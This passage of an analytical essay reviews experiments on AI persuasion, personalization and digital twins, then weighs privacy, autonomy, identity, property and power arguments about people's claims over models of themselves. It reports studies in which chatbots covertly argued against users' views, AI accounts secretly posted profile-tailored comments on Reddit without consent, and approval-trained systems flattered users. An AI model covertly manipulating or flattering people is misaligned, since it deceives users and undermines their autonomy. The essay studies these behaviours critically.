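
With the basic instruction, a conversation moved people by 8.34 points, so personalization's effect was about a twentieth as large. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, which may be a more serious problem for listeners than personalization.

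The gain may be small because people tell the chatbot what it needs to know. These conversations lasted seven turns on average. If Elena says the judo club is too expensive, that is more useful to the chatbot than her age or party. But this can't be the whole explanation, because tailoring did little for written messages either. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports opinion shifts of about 2.5 to 4 points in two experiments, with no evidence that microtargeted messages beat a single generic one.

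### Why 48.7 percent and 0.43 points are hard to compare

Part of the difference between the two results comes from their units. Suppose half the people who debate an uninformed GPT-4 end up on its side, which is odds of 1 to 1. Raising those odds by 48.7 percent makes them 1.487 to 1, so the share rises to 1.487 / 2.487, or 60 percent. If only 5 percent would have ended up on its side, the same increase in odds raises the share to just over 7 percent. A change in odds therefore sounds larger than the change in the number of people, especially when few people change sides.

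Hackenburg and colleagues instead report the average movement along a 100-point scale. The two measures can give very different figures for the same change. If everyone moves from 48 to 52, the average rises by four points, but the share above the midpoint rises from zero to 100 percent.

The difference in units probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the results, since it would be surprising if an average shift of less than half a point raised the share of people persuaded by ten points. But Salvi and colleagues' interval is wide enough to include effects close to zero. The *Science* experiments were far larger and measured the effect of personalization much more precisely, so they should carry more weight for chat assistants, which normally write at length. A larger version of the debate experiment would be more informative about two-line replies on social media.

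### Richer profiles and chat histories

Neither experiment gave the AI anything like YouTube's record of Elena's viewing. A persuader can learn little about someone from six demographic facts, and Peng and colleagues' digital twins also distinguished between people less well when given such facts instead of a full survey record. Until recently, researchers had hardly tested even basic profiles. Only one of the studies reviewed in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) explicitly used personalization.

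In the test closest to real life, researchers from the University of Zurich had AI accounts post 1,783 comments over four months on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people publish an opinion and award a symbol to anyone who changes it. The participants didn't know about the experiment. For some comments, another language model read the person's posting history and inferred their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The Decoder reports that these personalized comments changed people's views 18 percent of the time, the highest rate in the study. According to a summary by the headset maker VIVE, generic comments written without a profile came second, at nearly six times the rate of human commenters, so much of the bots' success didn't depend on profiles. The forum's moderators objected strongly to the personalization and the lack of consent.

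Tailoring can also backfire if the profile is wrong. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed people six short appeals from cancer charities and let them divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Some appeals were generic, some suited the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some suited a very different person. Correct tailoring made appeals more effective in one experiment, with 642 people, and false tailoring made them less effective in the other, with 658. So if an agency's model wrongly lists Elena as an older religious conservative, its appeals may work less well on her than a generic one.

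Tailoring messages to personality is a less reliable way to persuade people than is commonly believed. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (Xu, Zhou and Zhao, 2026) reports three experiments with 618 people in total. Matching messages to personality gave limited and inconsistent results until the researchers made every version stick to the product's core features. A message written for an adventurous reader can easily become a message about adventure, with too little about the product.

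Companies are collecting information that none of these experiments used. According to *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), ChatGPT has let users connect their financial accounts and save "financial memories" since June 2026. An assistant that has Elena's salary, rent and debts could tailor an offer to her much more closely than one that has only her age and party. The small effects in the *Science* experiments are therefore weak evidence about what such an assistant could do.

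### Many conversations instead of one

People can also talk to a chat assistant for more than ten minutes. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five days. The chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations in one group, a profile from a long questionnaire in another, and no personal information in a third.

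People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot each day and became more willing to take its advice. Personalization did not significantly affect how close they felt. After the first conversation, both personalized groups were less willing to take advice than the third group, perhaps because the chatbot seemed presumptuous. The chatbot with memory had nothing to remember yet, so its instructions to personalize may alone have caused this reluctance.

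In a final task, people whose chatbot had remembered their conversations accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions, but no more of its impossible ones. The rate at which they revealed personal details also rose faster over the five days. Akbulut and colleagues treat both results as exploratory, and the effects are small. The increase in disclosure still matters because a company that remembers what Elena says may get more information for its model of her.

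*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) is the longest test of covert persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a chatbot with the usual features and had American voters use it for four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these groups also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

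Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, which was not statistically significant. The one open conversation moved it by 21 points. These figures count people who started or stopped supporting the payment, so they aren't comparable with the points in the *Science* experiments. On a five-point attitude scale, the average shift was 0.05 for the covert argument and 0.49 for the open conversation, or roughly 1 and 12 percent of the scale's range. The open conversation was therefore about as effective as those in earlier experiments.

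The covert version failed partly because it rarely had an opportunity to persuade. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage it. When the chatbot did raise basic income, its sentences on the subject totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users still rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less inclined to keep using it.

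This experiment doesn't measure how much personal knowledge adds to persuasion, because it had no group in which a chatbot tried to persuade people it knew nothing about. The chatbot used each person's existing view to decide which side to argue, and the researchers asked existing AI users to bring a summary from their usual assistant. The experiment does suggest that familiarity and eight weeks of access do little to help a chatbot persuade someone if it can only drop hints. A company could make its chatbot argue more forcefully, but users would then be more likely to notice the attempt to persuade them.

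### Choosing whom to approach, and when

A model that accurately predicts what people will do can be bad at choosing whom to persuade. Suppose Elena has a 90 percent chance of joining the judo club without an advertisement and a 91 percent chance with one, while Tom's chance would rise from 20 to 35 percent. An agency that picks the most likely customers will choose Elena, although the advertisement would hardly affect her. To choose Tom, it needs to predict the difference an advertisement makes. It has to estimate this from randomized trials on many other people, because each person either sees the advertisement or doesn't, so the difference can never be observed in one person.

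Velez and colleagues came close to testing this kind of selection. Before the covert persuasion began, they replayed each person's earlier chats to predict how often that person would bring up a subject suitable for persuasion. People in the top third of predictions went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third. But the top third changed their views no more than the others. With so few persuasive conversations in any group, the experiment might have missed a modest difference.

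In the contest with the debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues examined whether 14 characteristics of the listeners affected the AI's lead over its human rivals. Only two clearly did, with the lead larger among people who initially disagreed with the proposal and among those who knew less about the issue. Because these results compare AI with human persuaders, they don't show whom AI persuades most. They do suggest that a company might learn more from asking people whether they agree with a proposal and how much they know about the issue than from a long demographic profile.

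None of these experiments directly tested whether a message is more persuasive when a model chooses the audience. To test this, researchers would let a model choose one group, choose another group at random, and then randomly decide who in each group receives the message. A larger effect in the model's group would show that the model's selection had helped.

None of them randomly varied the timing of a message either. Velez and colleagues' chatbot waited for a suitable subject to come up before raising basic income, but they didn't compare this with raising it at random. They found a larger effect, 0.099 standard deviations instead of 0.034, among people who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, and an effect of 0.059 among those who had one in the previous seven days. This would make sense if the influence faded within days, in which case reaching Elena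 the evening before she votes or signs a contract could matter a great deal. But people who happened to talk about the economy that day may have differed in other ways, so an experiment is needed to tell whether timing caused the difference.

An assistant might also watch for signs of a receptive mood. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) examines AI that adapts to physiological signals without telling the user, although adapting during a conversation differs from deciding when to start one.

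### Rehearsing on a simulated person

Simile and competitors such as Aaru and Expected Parrot sell simulations of how people react to prices and marketing messages, according to *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026). An agency can use such a service to find the message that works best on average, but it is harder to find the one that works best on a particular person.

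In one of their studies with digital twins, Peng and colleagues asked people and their twins how far six forms of online tracking and advertising violated privacy. On average, the twins ranked the six in nearly the same order as the people did, with a correlation of 0.88. But the correlation between individual people's ratings and those of their own twins was close to zero wherever the researchers could calculate it.

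Digital twins predict a person's reaction to a message more accurately when they are given that person's reactions to similar messages. Han, Devkota and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins*, used 301 young smokers' ratings of messages about quitting. They gave language models a smoker's profile and seven ratings, then had them predict three more on a five-point scale. The best twins were exactly right 45 to 49 percent of the time, depending on the question. Models without the person's earlier ratings reached at most 39 percent.

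But the ratings leaned positive, so a model could get many right by guessing "good". On a measure that corrects for chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the best twins scored only about 0.2 to 0.3. The smokers rated how helpful a message seemed, and Han and colleagues did not test whether the messages their twins rated highly helped anyone quit.

Clicks are a stricter test than ratings, and simulated audiences have trouble predicting them. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) describes Maiorano's comparison using headline experiments from the website Upworthy. A panel of ten simulated readers ranked the headlines less accurately than a single prompt about a generic reader. In other work the paper reviews, simulated people predicted reactions to posts less well than a simple word-frequency classifier. Simulated customers in that work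 also voiced half the resistance of real people who had declined to buy, so an agency that rehearsed its pitch on them would be overconfident.

The third method in the *Science* experiments comes closest to a complete test. At each turn, the chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies, a second model predicted how far each would change the listener's mind, and the chatbot sent the highest-scoring one to a real person. Predicting the reactions of listeners in general added 2.32 points in open-weight models, but only 0.63 in commercial ones. Including the individual's data in the prediction added less than one further point. The researchers used a short profile, so a detailed twin might do better, but testing that would require choosing messages with the twin and sending them to the person it models.

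### Systems trained to win approval

A system can influence people even if it isn't designed to promote a particular opinion. Recommendation systems learn from what keeps users watching, and developers train chatbots partly on which answers users prefer. If Elena likes being told that she is right, a system trained for her approval may tell her so more often.

Akbulut and colleagues review several experiments on how AI affects its users. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic advice (advice that flatters or agrees too readily) can make people less willing to be considerate in a conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues found that repeated exposure to such advice can affect people's satisfaction with their social lives. Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users and, separately, whether it could read past chats. Relationship-seeking had some effect on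 attachment. Access to past chats had no effect on how appealing people found the chatbot or on their social and emotional health, but it made them more likely to see the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool.

These results suggest that the chatbot's manner is the main cause, much as the persuasion experiments suggest that the main cause is the information it supplies. A chatbot can flatter Elena using what she has just typed. A stored model of her might help it flatter her more skillfully, but these experiments didn't include a flattering chatbot that learns one user's weaknesses over months.

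What makes an AI more persuasive can also make people like it less. *Annie, Are You Okay?* cites a study by Ruijten in which a dominant AI was more persuasive but less liked. Matching the AI's style to the user's personality made people like it more but didn't persuade them more. Velez and colleagues generated covertly and openly persuasive replies to opening messages from their experiment, then scored the replies with software that estimates what users prefer. The covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. Training for approval would therefore tend to discourage the open argument that moved people by 21 points.

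That gives Elena some protection from a chatbot that argues with her, but less from one that agrees with her. She has little reason to leave an assistant that remembers her problems and takes her side, and each time she returns she may tell it something that isn't yet in her profile.

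## Arguments for and against a moral claim over models of oneself

The experiments on persuasion give Elena only a modest reason to object to her profile, because most of a chatbot's influence doesn't depend on it. She might also object because she thinks YouTube shouldn't know her politics, or that no company should sell answers in her name, even if nobody ever uses that knowledge or those answers to change her mind.

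A moral claim is something other people owe Elena whether or not a law requires it. She might have a claim to see a model of herself, to have it deleted, to refuse to have it made, or only to limit how its holder uses it. An argument for one of these claims may not support the others. For example, if she objects only to a company showing its predictions to her insurer, the company can meet her objection by keeping the predictions to itself, without deleting the model.

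Writers on the subject appeal to privacy, autonomy, identity, property and power. Four cases help to test what they say:

- **The friend.** Ruth has known Elena for 25 years. She can predict what Elena will order, how she will vote and when she is about to quit a job.
- **The researcher.** A market researcher abroad has a model of a 38-year-old mother who does judo and plans to move. It predicts Elena well, although he has never heard of her and used none of her data.
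- **The hospital.** A hospital has an accurate twin of Elena. It consults the twin only if she is unconscious, to find out which treatment she would want.
- **The employer.** An employer asks a twin built from Elena's public posts whether she would stay in a stressful job. The twin wrongly answers that she would leave within a year, and she doesn't get the job.

Hardly anyone thinks Elena could rightly demand that Ruth forget her, so an argument that implies she could contains a mistake. Most people would also say the employer wronged Elena. The researcher and the hospital are harder to judge.

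### Privacy

The privacy argument treats inferring a secret like taking it:

1. It is wrong to take a person's secret without permission, for instance by reading her diary.
2. Someone who infers the secret ends up knowing what the diary's reader would know, and can do the same harm with it.
3. If two ways of learning a secret have the same result, and the person agreed to neither, both are wrong.
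4. So it is wrong to infer a person's secret without permission.

Holder illustrates the second premise with a well-known story about the American retailer Target. A man complained to a store in Minnesota that it had sent his teenage daughter coupons for baby clothes. He later apologized, because she had told him she was pregnant. Target had inferred this from her shopping, using a list of about 25 products. Holder argues that inferences can damage a person's dignity and reputation just as collected data can, and in this case the coupons did much the same harm as a leaked medical file. But the story describes one correct guess and doesn't include how many customers who weren't pregnant received the same coupons.

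An inference, unlike a stolen record, may also be wrong. In *Predictive privacy*, Mühlhoff (2023) distinguishes three kinds of attack on privacy. In an intrusion, someone gets hold of a confidential record. In a re-identification, someone works out whom an anonymous record describes, as the researcher Latanya Sweeney did when she found the governor of Massachusetts in hospital data that the state had released without names. In a prediction, a company compares what it knows about one person with data about many others and guesses the most likely answer, which may not be recorded anywhere. Mühlhoff calls the step from a statistic about a group to a claim about one of its members the "prediction gap". Smokers get cancer more often than other people, but that doesn't show whether Alice, who smokes, will get it.

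Mühlhoff concludes that a prediction's accuracy should not matter. By his definition, someone violates a person's predictive privacy by predicting personal information about her without her knowledge or against her will, in a way that could lead to unequal treatment. This covers the employer, even though its twin revealed nothing true about Elena. But her complaint is that the employer treated her unfairly, and it is doubtful that this is still a complaint about privacy. She could make the same complaint if the employer had relied on a horoscope, and nobody would say that the employer had invaded her privacy by doing so.

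One objection to the third premise is that people model one another all the time. Suppose Ruth sees Elena turn down wine at dinner and guesses that she is pregnant. Ruth now knows what she would have learned from the diary, but she has done nothing wrong. Friends could hardly be considerate without such guesses, and Ruth may just stop offering Elena wine. But she would have wronged Elena if she had learned the same thing by going through her trash for pharmacy receipts. How someone learns a secret therefore matters as well as what they learn.

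At dinner, Elena showed Ruth the evidence herself and could foresee what a friend might make of it, whereas a shopper can't foresee what a retailer will conclude from 25 ordinary products. Wachter and Mittelstadt similarly write in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* that data analysis is eroding the intuitive link between what people do and how others perceive them. The Oxford Internet Institute's *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2018), an early summary of their work, gives examples such as inferring susceptibility to depression from Facebook or Twitter use.

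A better third premise would be that it is wrong to set out to discover what a person is keeping to herself, by means she couldn't expect, without a good reason. This version doesn't imply that Ruth does anything wrong. It supports a right to refuse sensitive inferences and to have existing ones deleted. It also supports a right to see them, because Elena can't refuse inferences she doesn't know about. It supports at most a weak claim against a model that predicts only which judo video she will watch next. The researcher hasn't discovered anything about Elena either, and won't unless somebody uses his model on her.

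### Autonomy

The autonomy argument is about what a model lets its holder do:

1. People are entitled to make up their own minds.
2. Someone with an accurate model of a person can steer her choices without her noticing.
3. It is wrong to have that ability over a person without her consent.
4. So it is wrong to hold an accurate model of a person without her consent.

The persuasion experiments weaken the second premise, but they mostly tested arguments, and a company can also steer people by changing their surroundings. Hildebrandt (2019), in *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self*, argues that this doesn't require an accurate model, since manipulation depends on how a company rearranges those surroundings because it believes its inferences.

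Suppose Elena likes judo and cooking equally, and opens half of the videos she is shown of either kind. A platform that classifies her as a judo fan shows her 90 judo videos and 10 cooking videos. She opens 45 judo videos and 5 cooking videos, and this nine-to-one ratio appears to confirm the model. An engineer would notice the mistake by comparing the rates at which she opens each kind, which are both 50 percent, but not by counting clicks. Elena misses most of the cooking videos she would have enjoyed, without anyone having to persuade her of anything.

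Mühlhoff worries more that companies can predict temporary vulnerable states, such as loneliness, frustration or money trouble. He cites research describing how Facebook identified emotionally vulnerable teenagers to target them with advertisements. The experiments barely tested this kind of targeting, so the second premise may be true of a company that targets people in these states, even if a profile adds little to an ordinary conversation.

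The third premise is weaker. Ruth knows that Elena agrees to almost anything when she feels guilty. If Ruth used this to borrow money, Elena would have good reason to be angry, but Ruth doesn't wrong her just by knowing it. The same is true of doctors and teachers, who often know how to influence the people in their care. A company that earns more the longer Elena watches has a stronger motive to misuse what it knows than Ruth has. That is a reason to supervise the company closely, but it doesn't prove that the company wronged her by making the model.

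Accurate prediction also often helps the person being predicted, and sometimes it serves her autonomy. Jurcys and colleagues mention proposals to predict what patients who can no longer decide would have wanted. If Elena is unconscious and has left no instructions, her doctors can ask her brother, who would also have to guess, or use the twin. If the twin's predictions are right more often than his, respect for her choices is a reason to use them.

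That reason no longer applies if she has already decided otherwise. Suppose she wrote last year that she wants her brother to choose for her, even if he sometimes gets it wrong. A hospital that followed the twin instead might pick the treatment she would have preferred, but it would override a decision that was hers to make. Good intentions and high accuracy are therefore not enough to justify letting a model decide in someone's place. Jurcys and colleagues cite the philosophers Danaher and Nyholm, who consider informed consent a minimum requirement for making a digital duplicate of a person.

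The autonomy argument supports a right to refuse to let a model decide on one's behalf. Beyond that, it mainly supports limits on how a model is used, such as a ban on exploiting moments of distress, and a right to see enough of the model to notice when it is being used to steer one's behavior. It gives weaker support to a right to have the model deleted, because a recommender system can soon predict a user's behavior again from new clicks.

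Hildebrandt proposes what she calls agonistic machine learning, in which the people affected by a system learn how it works and can contest its design. In the video example, somebody chose to count clicks instead of comparing rates. Challenging that choice would do more for Elena than erasing her vector, and would also help everyone else the platform has misjudged in the same way.

### Identity

The identity argument compares a likeness of someone's mind with a likeness of her body:

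1. A person has a claim over the use of her face and voice.
2. She has this claim because other people take her face and voice to represent her.
3. Other people also take a model of her mind to represent her.
4. So she has the same claim over the model.

Jurcys and colleagues write that a digital twin will become a person's face in the digital world. Chi Onwurah MP, who chairs the House of Commons science, innovation and technology committee, made a similar comparison when she announced a bill on digital twins in August 2026. She argued that nobody has the right to impersonate a person for gain, so it should also be illegal to impersonate a person's preferences to make money or achieve political goals.

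The third premise is true only of some models. Jurcys and colleagues describe four stages of copying a person. Imitation copies a voice or a style, and simulation copies likely reasoning and preferences. Emulation produces a twin that acts for the person, for instance by answering her messages. Replication, which remains an aspiration, would try to continue her identity, perhaps after her death. If a twin accepts an invitation in Elena's name, her friends will expect her to come. YouTube's 1,152 numbers do not represent her to anyone in this way. Onwurah would apply the idea to any model that includes people's preferences, which stretches the comparison with impersonation too far.

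The claim over a face also has limits. Elena can't stop her neighbors from remembering hers, or a cartoonist from drawing it. A biographer may spend 600 pages describing how a living politician thinks. People can usually object only to particular uses, such as putting their face in an advertisement or making others believe they said something they didn't. If a model of the mind is like a face, the claim over it should have similar limits.

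A company might reply that the model also contains other people's data. When the employer's twin answers a question that Elena has never discussed, the answer comes largely from what the language model learned from strangers. For comparison, an actress who happens to resemble Elena may appear in any advertisement that doesn't present her as Elena. By the same reasoning, Elena has a claim over a twin that somebody presents as her, but not over the researcher's model or a language model's shared weights. The strangers' data make her complaint about such a twin stronger, because whoever presents it as her is attributing strangers' opinions to her.

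Jurcys and colleagues would protect a twin because it is an extension of the person, while Hildebrandt supports protection because no model can capture the person. She argues that people develop a sense of self in response to how others address them. Any description of Elena, including her own, produces a "me" seen from the outside and leaves out the "I" who considers the description and may reject it. There are also many ways to model a person from the same records. A gym might classify Elena's judo as a healthy habit, while an insurer classifies it as a risk of injury. According to Hildebrandt, people's agency depends on having several possible identities to navigate, and they lose some of it when a system reduces them to one.

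Hildebrandt's argument is compatible with people being predictable, because she doesn't claim that predictions fail. Ruth has no access to Elena's first-person point of view either, and still knows what Elena will order. The argument shows at most that no model should be treated as the final account of who somebody is. That is a good reason to let people contest a model, but a weak reason to forbid it. Drawing on the philosopher Hannah Arendt, Hildebrandt also stresses that people can always begin something new. A twin based on an old interview can't account for what they begin afterward, which is a reason to let such models expire.

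Religious writers have made related appeals to human dignity. In Onwurah's summary, Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical *Magnifica humanitas* calls for safeguarding personhood, in recognition of human uniqueness, and for avoiding excessive concentration of power. But a unique person can still be predictable. Elena's life as a whole is unlike anyone else's, yet she may choose between two videos the same way a million other people would. Being predictable doesn't reduce a person's dignity either, since someone with rigid habits has no less of it than someone impulsive. Personhood is a stronger argument against treating people as nothing more than their predictions than against predicting them.

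The identity argument supports all of the stronger rights over a twin that speaks or acts in Elena's name. She should be able to refuse the twin, see what it has said and have it deleted when she withdraws her permission. The argument supports only limits on use and a chance to object if the model is an embedding or an advertiser's label.

### Property

The property argument would give Elena the most control if it worked:

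1. Elena owns her personal data.
2. A twin of Elena gets its value mainly from those data.
3. Whoever owns the part that gives a thing its value also owns the thing.
4. So Elena owns her twin.

Jurcys and colleagues defend a person's moral claim over their digital twin with a metaphor from the anime *Ghost in the Shell*. The person's data are the ghost, and the software and computers that run the twin are the shell. A provider can replace the shell and still have the same twin, but a different person's data would make a different twin.

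They acknowledge that most American and European legal scholars reject ownership of data, so they defend it only for data that a person keeps in her own protected store, on her device or in a private cloud. They argue that these data meet three traditional conditions for property: clear boundaries, exclusive control by the person, and value to her. If Elena downloads her records from Google, Amazon and her fitness tracker and locks them behind a password, nobody else has that exact collection.

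This makes the first premise more plausible but leaves out most of the models Elena is worried about. YouTube has its own copy of her viewing log, so she doesn't have exclusive control over those data, and Jurcys and colleagues explicitly exclude anything outside her store. The argument is also somewhat circular. People want ownership because it would give them control, but on this account they need control before they can have ownership.

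Many records also concern more than one person. Elena's conversations with Ruth reveal as much about Ruth as about Elena. If both women own the conversations, either could presumably veto a twin trained on them, and neither would have the full control that Jurcys and colleagues associate with ownership.

They support the second premise by pointing out that an empty data vault is worth nothing. But a full vault can't answer questions either until somebody connects it to a model. The fact that a product is worthless without one ingredient doesn't show that the ingredient provides most of its value. In Peng and colleagues' tests, adding hours of someone's survey answers to a few demographic facts barely improved a twin's accuracy, though it did help tell people apart.

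The third premise is false as a general rule. A portrait of Elena is valuable as a likeness because of her face, but she doesn't own the canvas. The companies that make models can add that they designed the networks, bought the computers and paid the engineers. This is a strong objection to giving Elena the whole model, especially the shared weights. But work doesn't settle who owns the result. A mechanic who restores a stolen car doesn't become its owner. The objection therefore depends on whether the company was entitled to use the data. Even a company that owns a model may face limits on how it uses it, much as a photographer who owns a picture can't use it for every purpose.

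Jurcys and colleagues also make an economic case for a single owner, who has a reason to look after an asset because the owner receives all the benefits and bears all the costs. They link this to the Coase theorem, according to which clear property rights lead to an efficient result no matter who starts with them, as long as bargaining costs almost nothing. The theorem therefore gives no reason to assign the rights to Elena instead of YouTube. Its condition also wouldn't be met, because bargaining with billions of users would be expensive.

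Ownership could even leave people with less protection, because owners can sell. Suppose a survey company offers Elena €50 for her twin and all future rights to it. If she accepts, she can no longer object when an employer buys access. This fits badly with Jurcys and colleagues' comparison of a twin to an arm or a face, since most people don't think Elena should be able to sell those. If the comparison is right, she shouldn't be able to sign away her claim over the twin either, which would make it different from ordinary property.

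The argument works best for a twin that Elena builds herself from her own store of data. In that case it supports seeing, deleting and refusing, and it is the only one of the five arguments that directly supports moving the twin to another provider. Jurcys and colleagues add that the provider must not be able to cut her off from it. A hospital twin built this way would raise few objections. The argument supports very little for models that companies build from their own logs.

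A speculative objection to owning or deleting a twin is that it might have interests of its own. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that a very detailed simulation of a human mind might be conscious, and that an AI could do great wrong by creating huge numbers of them to study human psychology and then destroying them. He called this "mind crime". If Elena's twin were conscious, it would be hard to accept that she owned it, and deleting it might be like killing someone. But today's twins are very different from the simulations Bostrom describes. Most consist of a general language model and a few pages of text about a person. Whether language models have experiences is a separate question, and it arises just as much when they aren't imitating anyone. If they did, that would be a reason for caution about making twins as well as deleting them.

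### Power

The power argument is less about Elena's model than about who holds everybody's:

1. A few organizations hold predictive models of billions of people.
2. This gives them power over those people that the people can neither match nor check.
3. Such power is objectionable even while nobody abuses it.
4. So society should limit it or bring it under public control.

The first premise is hard to dispute, given the scale at which YouTube and Meta model their users. Onwurah says that if the platforms kept vast paper files on people instead, the public would accuse them of "Stalin-like surveillance". The comparison is exaggerated, because Stalin's police could arrest the people in their files. But even if whoever compiled a file had good intentions, a future owner or government might use it very differently.

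Mühlhoff calls this advantage "prediction power", and it is the clearest difference between a platform and Ruth. Ruth can predict perhaps a dozen people, who can predict her about as well and can stop confiding in her if she gossips. Elena can't predict YouTube's next decision about her feed and has little leverage over the company.

Concentration also makes mistakes more harmful. Suppose Elena applies to ten employers, and each has a one-in-five chance of wrongly rejecting her. The chance that all ten wrongly reject her is about one in ten million if they judge her independently, but one in five if they all rely on the same twin. Hildebrandt's concern about reducing people to a single identity is most convincing when, as here, a person has no alternative.

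However, deleting one person's data does almost nothing to reduce a platform's power. Mühlhoff gives the example of Facebook, which has more than two billion users. If only a small percentage of them state their sexual orientation, the company has several million examples from which to train a model that can estimate everyone else's. People who feel they have nothing to hide therefore help the company make predictions about people who do. Elena can't prevent this by keeping quiet, and whatever she discloses may expose somebody else.

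Mühlhoff wants the law to restrict large collections of anonymous data and the models trained on them. He would also let affected groups and the wider community exercise rights such as access and deletion. In *New paper*, which announces a joint article, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) also call for rules that reflect the collective effects of data use. A collective approach fits the problem better than individual rights do, but somebody has to decide on the group's behalf. Mühlhoff mentions research showing that Facebook posts can help predict depression and diabetes. Some people with depression would want such a model destroyed, while others might want its warnings. A regulator or a vote could settle the matter, but some of these people would not get the outcome they wanted.

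Breaking up the largest companies would not necessarily help Elena either. If 400 small firms each had a copy of her profile instead of four large firms, power would be less concentrated, but the profile could leak from a hundred times as many places.

A right to be removed from every model would also protect fraudsters. Suppose a bank has a million customers, 1,000 of them fraudsters, and half of the fraudsters use the right but only 2 percent of the honest customers do. The bank then has no history for 20,480 people, of whom 500, or 2.4 percent, are fraudsters. Among the customers who kept their files, the share is 0.05 percent. Because a person without a file is almost 50 times as likely to be a fraudster, the bank has good reason to be suspicious of everyone who used the right, including 19,980 honest people who wanted some privacy.

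The need to detect fraud is a convincing objection to an unlimited right to deletion, but not to deletion in general, because a bank can keep its records of suspicious payments and delete the rest of a profile. Banks could also justify fraud models more easily if people could challenge false alarms, since an honest customer can gain as much from having a file corrected as from having it deleted.

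The power argument mainly supports limits on how models are used, enforced by someone stronger than an individual customer. It also supports access to the models, though more for regulators and researchers than for Elena, who can't detect a pattern across millions of people from her own file. It can justify refusal to be modeled when a society bans a whole kind of model, such as one that estimates everyone's sexual orientation, but it gives Elena little reason to delete the model of her.

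### The four cases

With the weak premises corrected, the arguments give the following answers.

| Argument | Can Elena object to the friend? | The researcher? | The hospital? | The employer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Only if Ruth pries or tells others | Not until someone uses the model on her | Only if it makes sensitive inferences without her agreement | Yes, if the twin explores private matters |
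| Autonomy | Only if Ruth exploits what she knows | No | Yes, if she chose someone else to decide | Not on this ground |
| Identity | No | Only if he presents the model as her | Yes, if she never agreed to it | Yes, it gave false answers in her name |
| Property | No | No | Only if it took the twin from her own store | No, it used public posts |
| Power | No | Not because of this one model | Only if she can't check how it uses the twin | Yes, if many employers use the same twin |

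In the employer's case, Elena would need a right that applies before the decision, because deleting the twin after she has been rejected won't get her the job. Wachter and Mittelstadt propose such a right, a "right to reasonable inferences." It would cover high-risk inferences, which they define as those that invade privacy, damage a reputation, or are hard to verify but affect important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, an organization would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant and acceptable for the decision, and whether the data and method are accurate and reliable. The person could later challenge an unreasonable inference.

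The employer would struggle to give these explanations. Posts about judo and cooking are a strange basis for judging how long someone will stay in a job. The twin's predictions might be no more accurate than assuming that every new employee will stay.

Suppose the twin is right 95 percent of the time. Under Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal, the employer might be allowed to use it if the data and the purpose were also acceptable. Mühlhoff says predictive privacy is a stronger demand, because accuracy doesn't make it legitimate to treat people differently based on a prediction. His position protects the one candidate in twenty whom the twin gets wrong. But employers can't avoid predictions, since a job interview is also an attempt to predict how someone will behave, and interviewers make mistakes too.

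Wachter and Mittelstadt call their proposal a "right on how to be seen", which sounds like more than anyone could reasonably claim. They accept that the right has to be balanced against trade secrets, free expression and the freedom to run a business. Elena has no right to an interviewer's good opinion, but she can reasonably ask for a chance to respond. An interviewer who doubts that she would stay can ask her about it, and she can mention that she spent nine years in her last job. She can't respond to the twin's answers unless the employer tells her what they were before making a decision.

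## Rules on making and using such models

Some rules apply before there is a model of Elena to delete. Lawmakers could require her consent before anyone models her, let her refuse or restart the model, restrict how its holder uses it, or restrict what it learns. Existing law contains parts of all four approaches.

### Consent before a model is made

The most direct proposal is Chi Onwurah's British bill on digital twins, which she introduced on September 9, 2026. The long title of the UK Parliament's *Personal Data (Digital Twins) Bill* (2026) covers software that uses or holds personal data for "modelling the preferences or behaviours of a person", as well as people's rights over that use. Onwurah's briefing, *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, proposes a ban on creating a digital twin without the person's explicit consent, which a child under 13 could not give. The ban would have exemptions,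 such as for educational research and for people who have died.

Her provisional definition of a digital twin joins three parts with "and", so a model has to meet all of them. It must be a digital replica or electronic representation of an individual, its maker must have created it to "simulate human appearance and/or cognitive performance", and it must have characteristics such as speech, knowledge, personality, values or preferences.

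The definition clearly covers a language model that answers surveys as Elena would, but probably not YouTube's embedding of her. The embedding represents an individual and arguably contains her preferences, but engineers created it to rank videos, and calling that a simulation of her mind is a stretch. A lawyer could reply that predicting someone's choice simulates a small part of her thinking, but by that argument a supermarket that prints coupons for whatever she usually buys is simulating her too. ChatGPT's notes about her allergies would also fall outside the definition, because they describe her without imitating her.

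Chi Onwurah MP clearly wants a broader definition than this, since her press release describes one that includes any algorithm or model that includes people's preferences. That would cover the embedding and the list of birthday presents for Elena on Ruth's phone. The narrow wording misses most of the models Onwurah complains about, while the broad one covers almost any software that stores information about a customer. The bill's drafters could instead define a twin by what its holder does with it, for example as stored information used to predict one identified person's behavior, and exempt private use between friends.

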